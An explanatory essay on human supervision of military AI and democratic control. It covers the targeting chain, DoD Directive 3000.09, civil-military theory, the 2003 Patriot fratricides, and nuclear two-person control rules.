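# Human supervision of military AI and democratic control of the people who do it

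## What supervising military AI involves and what democratic control requires

Human supervision of military AI means checking, approving, restraining and, if necessary, switching off the AI that armed forces use in war. Most of this AI is software that sorts information. It picks out vehicles in drone footage, matches intelligence reports with one another, ranks possible targets and suggests what to strike them with. Some military AI also steers weapons. Governments that field such systems generally promise that a human will stay responsible for the use of force. Keeping that promise depends on soldiers, civil servants, lawyers, company engineers and politicians, and on the people who select and train them and can move or dismiss them.

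Engineers and psychologists study whether a person can judge a machine's output well enough to correct it. Scholars of civil-military relations study how a society keeps control of its armed forces. The practical question between these fields is whether a supervisor who thinks the machine is wrong, or that the order behind it is wrong, can stop the strike, keep their job afterwards, and bring the matter before an elected body.

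### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose a surveillance drone films a covered truck beside a farm building. Software compares the image with its training data and labels the truck a probable missile launcher. It then connects the truck with a radio signal from the same area, adds it to a list of candidate targets, and proposes an aircraft and a bomb for the strike. These steps follow the order that US forces teach as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

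An intelligence analyst reviews the proposed target first. She can reject it if the truck is carrying grain rather than a launcher. To tell the difference, she has to know what a launcher looks like under a tarpaulin and what the software tends to get wrong, and she needs enough time to look at the footage herself. If she passes the target on, the people who review it after her may see only her conclusion and never watch the footage.

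A legal adviser then reviews the strike. In the US forces this is a judge advocate, a uniformed military lawyer, who considers whether the truck is a military objective, whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. The commander can overrule this advice, so the lawyer can stop a strike only by persuading others, whereas the commander can refuse to approve it. After approval, the operator who guides or releases the weapon can still break off the attack, for instance if a family walks into view.

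The number of people at this end of the chain varies a good deal. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts three to six for a typical strike by one small Ukrainian or Russian drone. They include a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. CSIS treats that headcount as a burden that only software can relieve. It may well be a burden, but each job that software takes over also removes a person who could have objected.

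Other people could have stopped the strike months or years earlier. A tester could have found that the software confuses covered trucks with launchers in winter light, and held it back from use. But testing can end at delivery. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). An engineer at the company that built the model may know of faults that no user has encountered. The defence minister, in the United States the secretary of defense, sets policy on who must approve which strikes and influences who fills the posts. A legislator cannot stop this particular strike, but she can use budgets, statutes and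 hearings to change how the armed forces handle later ones.

The people nearest the strike know the most about the truck but the least about the software, and they have the least time. The engineer and the tester know the software but will never hear of the truck. The eight people who could object may also rely on one another, so they shouldn't be counted as eight independent checks. If the commander relies on the lawyer, the lawyer on the analyst, and the analyst on the software, one wrong label passes through every step and gains another approval at each. Automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice when one could have known better, makes this more likely.

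### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

The software in the example is a decision support system, which sorts data and recommends targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. If the commander had sent a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) to search the valley for launchers, and it had found and struck the truck without further approval, the munition would have been an autonomous weapon.

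A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action, and a human on the loop if it acts while a person watches and can stop it. US policy still counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous, because it can fire without a person's approval. The Pentagon calls it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

The phrase "human in the loop" is more common in officials' statements than in the rules. Before the Pentagon revised its autonomous weapons policy in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. It has since appeared in doctrine. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its manual on choosing targets, without publishing it. Bloomberg's reporters saw a copy, and their account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role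 For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The manual describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is a move from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that the speed of future war might call for completely autonomous systems, but also that reliance on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. Asked about the manual, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official and the manual can both be right, since the manual's chapter concerns the future, but how much the official's assurance covers depends on which decisions count as critical.

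### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an internal order that the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in January 2023. Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An example is a homing missile that a pilot has aimed at one aircraft.

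The text does not specify which level of human judgment is appropriate. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, explained that human judgment in this sense requires a person to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require manual control or a human in the loop. Once the person has decided, the weapon may run on its own. So the commander who sends the loitering munition over the valley has exercised the required judgment before any person or machine has seen the truck. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects a number of news reports by noting that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

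American diplomats defend the open wording as deliberate. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), they argue that no single threshold fits every weapon, since a defensive counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less live human input than a loitering munition over a city. They also argue that the law of war already requires human judgment about who is a lawful target and how much civilian harm is acceptable, and that a fixed standard would slow US forces against enemies who follow none. More than 70 states disagreed at talks in Geneva in March 2026 and backed a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or something close to it. The US delegation rejected the word "control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care". *Human Responsibility Retained* partly supports the American position but warns that a flexible standard could leave only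 nominal oversight when machines generate large numbers of targets. It recommends minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions.

US allies use similarly flexible wording. The Cove, a website of the Australian Army, lists the American phrase alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". No treaty is about to make this wording more precise, so for now national defence ministries decide what is appropriate. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to spend two years working out an instrument on autonomous weapons, but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding one.

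Much of the directive is more concrete than its central phrase. The armed services must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get more input from the operator. The rules on overseers' competence are also fairly demanding. Operators need displays they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the services must certify that their operators are trained.

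Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US officer. They must approve it again before it goes into use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. At the first stage, the officials verify, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things other than the target, and that a preliminary legal review is complete. At the second, they look for test results, working safeguards, adequate training and a full legal review. The weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms, mission, setting or kinds of target change substantially.

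Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they fire only at objects, not people, and either defend bases, ships and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack or protect deployed drones. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review at the request of any one of the four officials who would otherwise take part in it, but the weapon must still be tested and allow for human judgment.

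The officials who carry out the review all belong to the executive branch. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, so senators have some say over who the reviewers are, but the directive gives Congress no vote on a particular weapon.

### Why the directive reaches weapons better than decision support

The truck on the list would never come before the senior reviewers. The directive's opening provisions exclude autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which easily covers software that only ranks targets and shows them on a screen. If a lawyer argued that the software forms part of a weapon, it could still avoid review under the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as semi-autonomous even when it finds and identifies potential targets, cues them to an operator and prioritises those already selected,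 provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select. Because the analyst clicked "approve", a human selected the target under this definition and there is no review, regardless of how long she looked before clicking.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by function, as something that selects and engages targets without further intervention, yet officials still apply the definition to the flying weapon rather than the software that commands it. CSIS proposes to close part of this gap by extending the definition to any software agent that commands weapons and can select and engage targets on its own. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them wholesale. The wider definition would cover the fully automatic command software that its proponents expect soon. It would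 still exclude a targeting list that a tired analyst approves in bulk, because it too applies only where no human operator intervenes.

The law of war governs any strike, including one suggested by decision-support software, and a 2021 Pentagon memorandum sets out six tenets for responsible AI. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, told reporters that the tenets were a memo and not a department instruction, and four of the ten officials in the KJZZ account said their projects' requirements were not aligned with them. Top Pentagon officials must twice approve a missile that chooses its own target, but software that recommends targets to a thousand people needs no comparable approval.

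### Whether the Pentagon has rewritten the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, broadly aims to speed up the use of AI in national security. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later in June. Gallego (2026) feared that a rapid rewrite might compress testing or curtail the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force, and asked for details of how the department would limit those risks.

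No new text had become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so it is unknown whether an update exists or what it changes. There are faint signs that the old standard still holds. In November Emil Michael, who helps conduct the senior review as under secretary for research and engineering, told a conference that "we have to have appropriate human judgment at every level", according to the Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*. That is close to the wording of the 2023 directive, which remains the latest public version. The lack of a published update is little evidence that nothing has changed, however, since the Pentagon revised its targeting manual in April and the public learned of it from a news agency. Congress may yet write its own rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with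 provisions that stress human judgment and also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Civilian control and democratic control

Everything in the directive serves civilian control, which means that the armed forces obey civilian leaders, usually the head of government and the defence minister. Democratic control also requires that law, a legislature, courts and voters limit those leaders. Civilian control can exist without democratic control. For most of the twentieth century, the Soviet armed forces obeyed a civilian party whose leaders voters could not remove.

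A memo of 30 November 2026 shows how civilian control and democratic control can diverge in a democracy. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A new command of this rank needs authorisation by statute. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo set out plans to confer with Congress by the end of December, but also stated that if legislation did not come, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The secretary may have enough authority to do this. Civilian control would be preserved, because the secretary is a civilian, but democratic control also depends on whether Congress can still block the command by declining to act.

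The classic theory deals mostly with obedience to civilians. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished two ways to secure it. Under subjective control, a civilian group such as a party or a class takes control of the armed forces and fills them with people who share its outlook. Under objective control, civilians let officers run professional military matters, and in return officers stay out of politics and carry out what the state decides. Huntington favoured objective control because it keeps the forces effective and politically neutral.

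His bargain assumes that officers have expertise that civilians lack. AI weakens that assumption because the company that trained the model now holds part of the relevant knowledge, and the colonel who approves the model's output may understand it no better than the minister does. Professional autonomy then protects the judgment of officers who may not know enough to make it. Subjective control looks no better, because a leader who fills the approving posts with loyalists will have a human in every loop but none who objects.

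Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, replaced the bargain with a relationship between employer and employee in *Armed Servants* (2003). Civilians are the principals, who want something done. Soldiers are the agents, who do it and know more about it than the principals. The agents can "work", which means doing what the civilians would want if they could see everything, or "shirk", which means following their own preferences instead. Civilians choose how closely to monitor, because monitoring costs money and effort, and whether to punish what they find. Feaver's full model has more moves, but its core fits in one line. An officer works when

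$$g < d \times s \times c$$

where *g* is what she gains by going her own way, *d* the chance that civilians detect it, *s* the chance that they punish it once they have, and *c* what the punishment costs her. If the gain is worth 2, the punishment costs 20 and civilians punish half of what they detect, she works only if the chance of detection exceeds one in five.

AI can raise or lower *d*. A log records that an analyst approved a target but not whether she thought about it, so an unexamined approval looks the same as a careful one. But the log may also show that she approved forty targets in ten minutes, which a minister in 1990 could hardly have found out. Detecting this takes little effort if someone with the authority to read the log does so.

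Feaver insisted that civilians have a right to be wrong, so an officer who blocks a foolish but lawful order is shirking. That argument does not extend to unlawful orders, and in a democracy the minister is not the officer's only principal. A refusal that the minister regards as disobedience may be the legislature's only sign that the minister has broken the law, but it is useful only if the legislature learns of it.

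In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, describes two obstacles to democratic control of AI in national security. National security work is one black box, because secrecy hides it from the public, most courts and many legislators. AI is another, because even its users often cannot tell why it produced a given result. When governments use AI in national security, outsiders cannot see what the officials are doing, and the officials cannot fully see what the AI is doing. For example, a committee that obtains the file on a truck labelled "probable launcher" might find that no one in the room can say where the label came from. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons partly addresses the second problem by calling for technology that is transparent to and explainable by "relevant personnel".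 Those personnel work for the department, so the requirement does not make its work more visible to outsiders.

### Competence, independence and answerability

These theories yield three tests for any group of overseers: competence, independence and answerability. Overseers are competent if they have the knowledge, time and information to judge what the system proposes. Evidence of competence includes their training, the seconds they have per target, their access to the original footage, and their record of errors caught and missed. They are independent if they can object without losing their post, rank or career. Evidence of independence includes who writes their appraisals, who can remove them, and what happened to the last person who objected. They are answerable if what they see reaches an elected body that can act on it. A military lawyer might talk commanders out of bad strikes every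 week and still fail this third test if no legislator ever learns that the software keeps proposing them.

An arrangement that improves one of these can damage another. Suppose a targeting cell has two analysts. One has worked with the software for nine years and knows that it mistakes irrigation pipes for launch tubes. She also helped to tune it, her promotions depend on a unit that counts its strikes, and she hopes to work for the manufacturer when she leaves. She is competent but probably captured, meaning that she has drifted towards serving the organisation she is supposed to check. The other analyst arrived three weeks ago on a two-year tour. He owes nobody in the cell anything and would willingly object, but he can't yet recognise the software's mistakes. Shorter postings would make analysts more independent but less able to spot errors, and longer postings would do the reverse. Pairing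 the two analysts helps only if she tells him what the software gets wrong, and she has little to gain from doing so.

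## Rotation and expertise in Patriot missile crews

In 2003 some US Army crews operating Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, were in much the same position as the analyst who arrived three weeks ago. A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches objects that software has already identified. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. The software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data as today's models do, so its particular mistakes are less relevant today than the problem the crews faced, which was deciding quickly whether to trust a system that had nearly always been right.

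### Automatic mode

Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises the engagement (a human "in the loop"), and in automatic mode unless an operator halts it (a human "on the loop"). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he writes that one of the contractor's engineers told him they had adapted the logic for automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded airspace, where software can more easily mistake one object for another.

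When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to approve each step. Patriot reportedly had near misses with friendly aircraft but hit none, and the Army came out of the war confident. In 1992 Hawley described the dangers in a paper and argued for caution with the people who developed the system and its training, but he did not persuade them. By his account, the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training.

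### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, its flight path met a Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile heading straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and the navigator.

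A Royal Air Force board of inquiry found in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) that the crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. The crew were fully trained, but the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed. The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of those that Iraq was known to have.

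The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault that its own crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

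### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could choose a target but not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, heading back to their carrier. A Patriot battery reported one of them as an incoming missile, and the air defence command centre marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery also detected a missile and concluded it was under attack. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's finding that these reports made all the operators more confident. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and Lieutenant Nathan White was killed. Neither Central Command's summary nor Hawley's account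 gives the time the operators had to decide.

Hawley describes the launch differently. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track. The tactical director at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the jet. If this is right, nobody decided to shoot. The director either did not know what mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. An experienced operator should know the mode without having to think, so the F/A-18 shootdown is better evidence about expertise than the Tornado shootdown.

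An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and Central Command eventually announced that it would discipline no one. An operator who held fire and let a real missile through could hardly have counted on the same treatment as these crews, who had followed the machine.

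Ivor Caplin, a junior British defence minister, told Parliament in May 2004 that he had placed the Tornado summary in the library of the House of Commons (Caplin, 2004). Central Command took more than 20 months to release its F/A-18 findings, and it released only a summary.

### How good the system looked from the control station

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, and about 60 batteries were tracking them. The panel estimated that this gave Patriot millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a tiny error rate could kill someone.

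Patriot engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one engagement in five was a mistake, even though two fatal errors in millions of observations looks nearly perfect. When the symbol appears, a crew needs to know the error rate per engagement, but very little in its daily work would suggest it.

The panel found that a largely automatic procedure, with operators who had learned to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator involvement and control. It also criticised the encrypted IFF, which had performed badly in many exercises and had not been fixed. Another criticism was that weak data links could leave a battery "very much alone".

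### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, whose laboratory investigated, thinks it is unreasonable to expect reliable vigilance of this kind. Automation had turned operators from controllers into monitors. People are bad at watching for rare events and slow to understand them when they happen. Operators also need to know more than before, because they must understand how the machine's logic leads to its actions to overrule it sensibly.

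The Army's training had not kept up. It focused on certifying crews for the duty roster and measured success by whether they carried out drills correctly, so crews got little practice thinking through an ambiguous track. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He adds that air defence had operated for some twenty years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined, and that officials would confidently declare the requirement met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console.

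He wrote in 2017 that crews left the job of controlling air battles before they had mastered it, and that "routine Army personnel practices" interfere with expertise. He does not say how many months postings lasted, compare long-serving crews with new ones, or report how long the soldiers involved in either incident had been in their jobs. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not discuss postings, and its full report is classified. The claim that short postings contributed to the three deaths is therefore an expert's inference, and no one has measured the effect. But he has a good record. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

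### From short postings to deference

The inference rests on a plausible chain of causes. The software identifies the objects, so an operator practises watching more than judging. Because the software rarely errs, the Army may move her to another job before she sees it make a mistake. Whatever she has learned goes with her unless someone writes it down and teaches it. Her replacement has trained on drills in which following the procedure is the right answer. When an unusual track appears, he has a minute to decide, instructions to engage early, and no experience of the software being wrong, so it is reasonable for him to defer to the software given what the Army has taught him.

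Some invented numbers show how much longer postings might help. Suppose that serious misidentifications turn up at one console at random, on average once every *m* years. An operator who stays *T* years then sees at least one with probability

$$P = 1 - e^{-T/m}$$

If errors come every four years on average, an operator has a 39% chance of seeing one in a two-year posting and a 78% chance in a six-year posting. If they come every thirty years, the chances are 6% and 18%. Longer postings therefore make operators much more likely to see uncommon errors, but most operators will finish even a long posting without seeing the rarest ones, which may be the ones that kill.

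Hawley wants hands-on training built around "tough cases". The Army had plenty of material for this, because incidents like those of 2003 kept recurring in operational tests of Patriot software whenever events departed from the script. However, he warns that simulators prepare crews poorly for extreme situations.

Even a veteran crew might have shot down the Tornado. Their doctrine was to fire early, the aircraft had not answered the IFF query, and the display showed a missile heading toward them. A soldier who suspected a false alarm would have had to risk the crew's lives by holding fire. Longer experience could have given that soldier better grounds for doubt, but the crew also needed a working link to headquarters and a doctrine that allowed them to wait.

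### The case for rotation, tested on Patriot

Armies have good reasons to rotate people. Future senior commanders need experience in more than one kind of unit, and newcomers may question habits that longer-serving members no longer notice. Short postings also make institutional capture less likely, and some governments value rotation as protection against coups.

The Patriot record gives some support to the argument for broad careers. The British board found that the Tornados' return route did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. An officer who had served both in a battery and in an air operations centre might have noticed the danger.

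Bringing in newcomers helped much less, because they learned to trust Patriot on the training course, before they reached a battery. The Army had made its crews less experienced after 1991, but this did not make the crews of 2003 more sceptical than their predecessors. Hawley, by contrast, had studied the system for decades and trusted it less the longer he studied it.

Hawley's case is some evidence against the theory that long service leads to capture, though he is only one man, and he worked in a research laboratory outside the batteries he criticised. A sergeant with ten years in one battalion, whose next promotion depended on its commander, might have known as much but been less willing to say it. Long experience probably makes someone a better overseer if a person outside the unit controls the overseer's career. Rotating the crews also did nothing about the system and training developers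 who had dismissed the warning in 1992. They were more likely than the operators to have been captured, if anyone was.

### What longer postings would cost

Hawley holds up as models high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the decks of aircraft carriers. He notes that several had to create subcultures that often put them at odds with their parent organisations. A close-knit group of specialists may be better at resisting a foolish order, but it may be just as good at resisting inspection, especially if no outsider understands its work. A legislature could find such a group harder to question than a crew of beginners.

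A soldier who spends six years at one console may also miss the varied posts that lead to promotion, unless the Army changes what it rewards. Skills fade when a machine does the work, so six years of monitoring could leave a senior operator bored and out of practice. Longer postings only make sense if operators regularly practice on difficult cases.

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that war. It was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came, because there is often too little time to ask permission before stopping one. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added checks to the chain of command, and taught trainees to question the software's identifications. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still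 held the authority to fire, and training had not become much longer.

### The AI workforce and its new career fields

The Pentagon can hardly manage how long its AI specialists stay in their jobs without knowing who they are. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that need AI skills. It had defined AI work roles but had not made anyone responsible for marking them in its personnel systems or set a timeline for doing so. The department later promised to mark the roles by September 2026 and finish related work by March 2027. As of September 2025, it had not given GAO a further update.

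In October 2026, a separate GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, cited the department's own count of 378 uses of AI and suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out the auditors' earlier recommendations. These include assigning responsibility and a timeline for identifying the workforce, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division that helps to teach the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest.

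The Army has meanwhile created careers for specialists. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that on 31 October 2025 it set up an officer field called 49B for AI and machine learning, and that officers with a few years' service could apply to transfer into it starting in January 2026. Those who transfer receive graduate-level training and hands-on experience in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems, according to Federal News Network's *Army launches AI and machine-learning career path for officers* (2025). The Army also established a robotics field for warrant officers, who are technical specialists, so that tactical units would have their own experts.

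More such careers may follow. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced new specialties and career paths along with the planned Autonomous Warfare Command (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The National Law Review notes that an Army order of 1 October expands the robotics fields and that a Senate bill would give a similar command dedicated career fields.

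None of these public announcements sets a minimum time in post. A career field lets an officer return to the same kind of work, which is better than leaving it for good, but it does not keep her with one system. She could spend ten years in AI, change systems every two years, and become an expert on machine learning without learning how her current targeting software fails. The 49B officers will also mainly build and maintain systems, while people from other branches approve the targets. The robotics warrant officers will be closer to the Patriot operator's position, because they serve in the units that use the machines.

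Frequent software updates make this harder. Hawley argues that crews must build trust in a system gradually, by learning from experience when it is reliable. An update can remove errors a veteran has learned to expect and introduce new ones. If the software changes every few months, an operator with six years' experience may have used the current version for only a few months, and she will need its developers to tell her what has changed.

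## Selection and two-person control in nuclear launch crews

The US Air Force keeps its land-based nuclear missiles, the Minuteman III, in silos, and pairs of officers in buried launch control centres monitor them day and night. Like Patriot crews, these officers spend almost all their time waiting for something that may never happen. But nuclear forces have the most developed rules for the people who supervise a dangerous system. They screen everyone who could misuse a weapon, and they try never to leave one person alone with it.

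### The Personnel Reliability Program

The Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended in 2022) sets the rules for screening. The programme covers missile and bomber crews, their commanders, technicians who work on the weapons, people who handle launch codes, and many guards. Cooks and clerks without access to weapons are exempt. A job that combines access with technical knowledge is "critical" and normally requires eligibility for Top Secret information. A job that involves access without technical knowledge, such as operating a crane that lifts warheads, is "controlled" and requires eligibility for Secret information.

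A certifying official in the unit decides on each candidate after reading their security investigation and personnel file, getting a medical opinion based on their health records, and interviewing them in person. The candidate also takes a drug test. Candidates must be dependable, alert, technically proficient, emotionally stable and loyal to the United States, and must have integrity, sound judgment and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) adds that people in designated command-and-control posts face random polygraph examinations.

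Screening continues for as long as someone holds the job. The certifying official must observe each person's behaviour frequently and may look at police, credit and mental health records. Everyone in the programme must report problems that could affect their own reliability or a colleague's.

The certifying official can suspend someone for up to three months at a time, and up to a year in total, without starting permanent removal. To remove someone permanently, which the manual calls decertification, the official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a second official must review and approve the decision. Only the head of the service or agency can reinstate the person. Removal is mandatory on some grounds, including drug trafficking, any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks, and "loss of confidence by the certifying official", which could cover almost anything.

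The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5210.42* (2012), since replaced, specified that losing certification was not a punishment. Decertification would still be a serious setback for a career missile officer. The services report their annual number of decertifications to an assistant secretary of defense, so the figures go to another part of the executive branch.

### Two people at every step

Commanders mark out "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical parts, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) required each of them to be certified and trained, and to know the task well enough to spot an incorrect act promptly, stop it and report it. Two people with only interim certification could not form a team. Being alone with an opportunity to tamper was a violation, even if the person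 touched nothing. A newer instruction has replaced this text but keeps the two-person concept.

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) apply the same idea to a launch by requiring two certified officers on duty. One may sleep during quiet periods, but both must be awake whenever the container of authenticators is unlocked. The officers use this secret material to check whether an order is genuine. Both must authenticate an order before they send a command to enable or launch a missile. They then turn two keys, which The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes as too far apart for one person to turn at the same time.

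Other crews provide a further check. A squadron has 50 missiles and five launch control centres, and normally at least two centres must be able to monitor each silo and block a launch. If only one centre sends a launch command, a timer delays the launch by at least 30 minutes so that the others can notice and cancel it. No individual or courier team is allowed to hold a combination of codes sufficient to launch a weapon.

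A rogue officer would therefore need to win over a partner and then get past the other centres. That may be easier than it sounds. Bruce Blair, a missile officer during the Nixon years who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, told the journalist Ron Rosenbaum that he had worked out how to launch his missiles without authorisation. Rosenbaum's Slate article, *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), gives the number of missiles as 200 in one place and 150 in another.

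### The arithmetic of pairs

If each officer would act improperly with probability *q*, and the two decide independently, both will do so with probability *q*². If *q* is one in a thousand, *q*² is one in a million.

Independence is a strong assumption. The two officers attended the same school, work for the same commander and may be friends. If a correlation ρ measures how closely their behaviour matches, the probability becomes

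$$P(\text{both}) = q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

When ρ is 0, this is *q*². When ρ is 1, the officers always act alike, so the second adds no protection. If *q* is one in a thousand, even a weak correlation (ρ = 0.1) raises the chance that both act improperly to about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher than for independent officers. Shared training, pressure from one commander or loyalty to the same leader could each raise ρ. Nobody has measured *q* or ρ for unauthorised launches, so these numbers only illustrate how much two-person control depends on the officers' independence.

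Two-person control makes it more likely that someone will refuse a genuine launch order. If each officer would independently refuse with probability *r*, the chance that at least one refuses is 2*r* − *r*², or nearly twice *r* when *r* is small. A larger crew would raise it further. One refusal might not stop a launch, because other centres can launch the same missiles. Still, an air force that wants enemies to believe its threats has a reason to choose people who will not refuse.

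### Major Hering's question

Two-person control is meant to stop people who act without orders, and it does not stop a valid order from the president. Authentication shows that the order is genuine, but not that it is lawful or that the president is sane. The president also does not need anyone's agreement. "He doesn't have to check with anybody," Dick Cheney said on television when he was vice president.

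In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to be a missile officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base. He recalled to Radiolab (2017) that each launch officer would control more firepower than all the generals in history. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, Hering asked his instructor privately after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He had assumed that checks prevented one man from launching on a whim.

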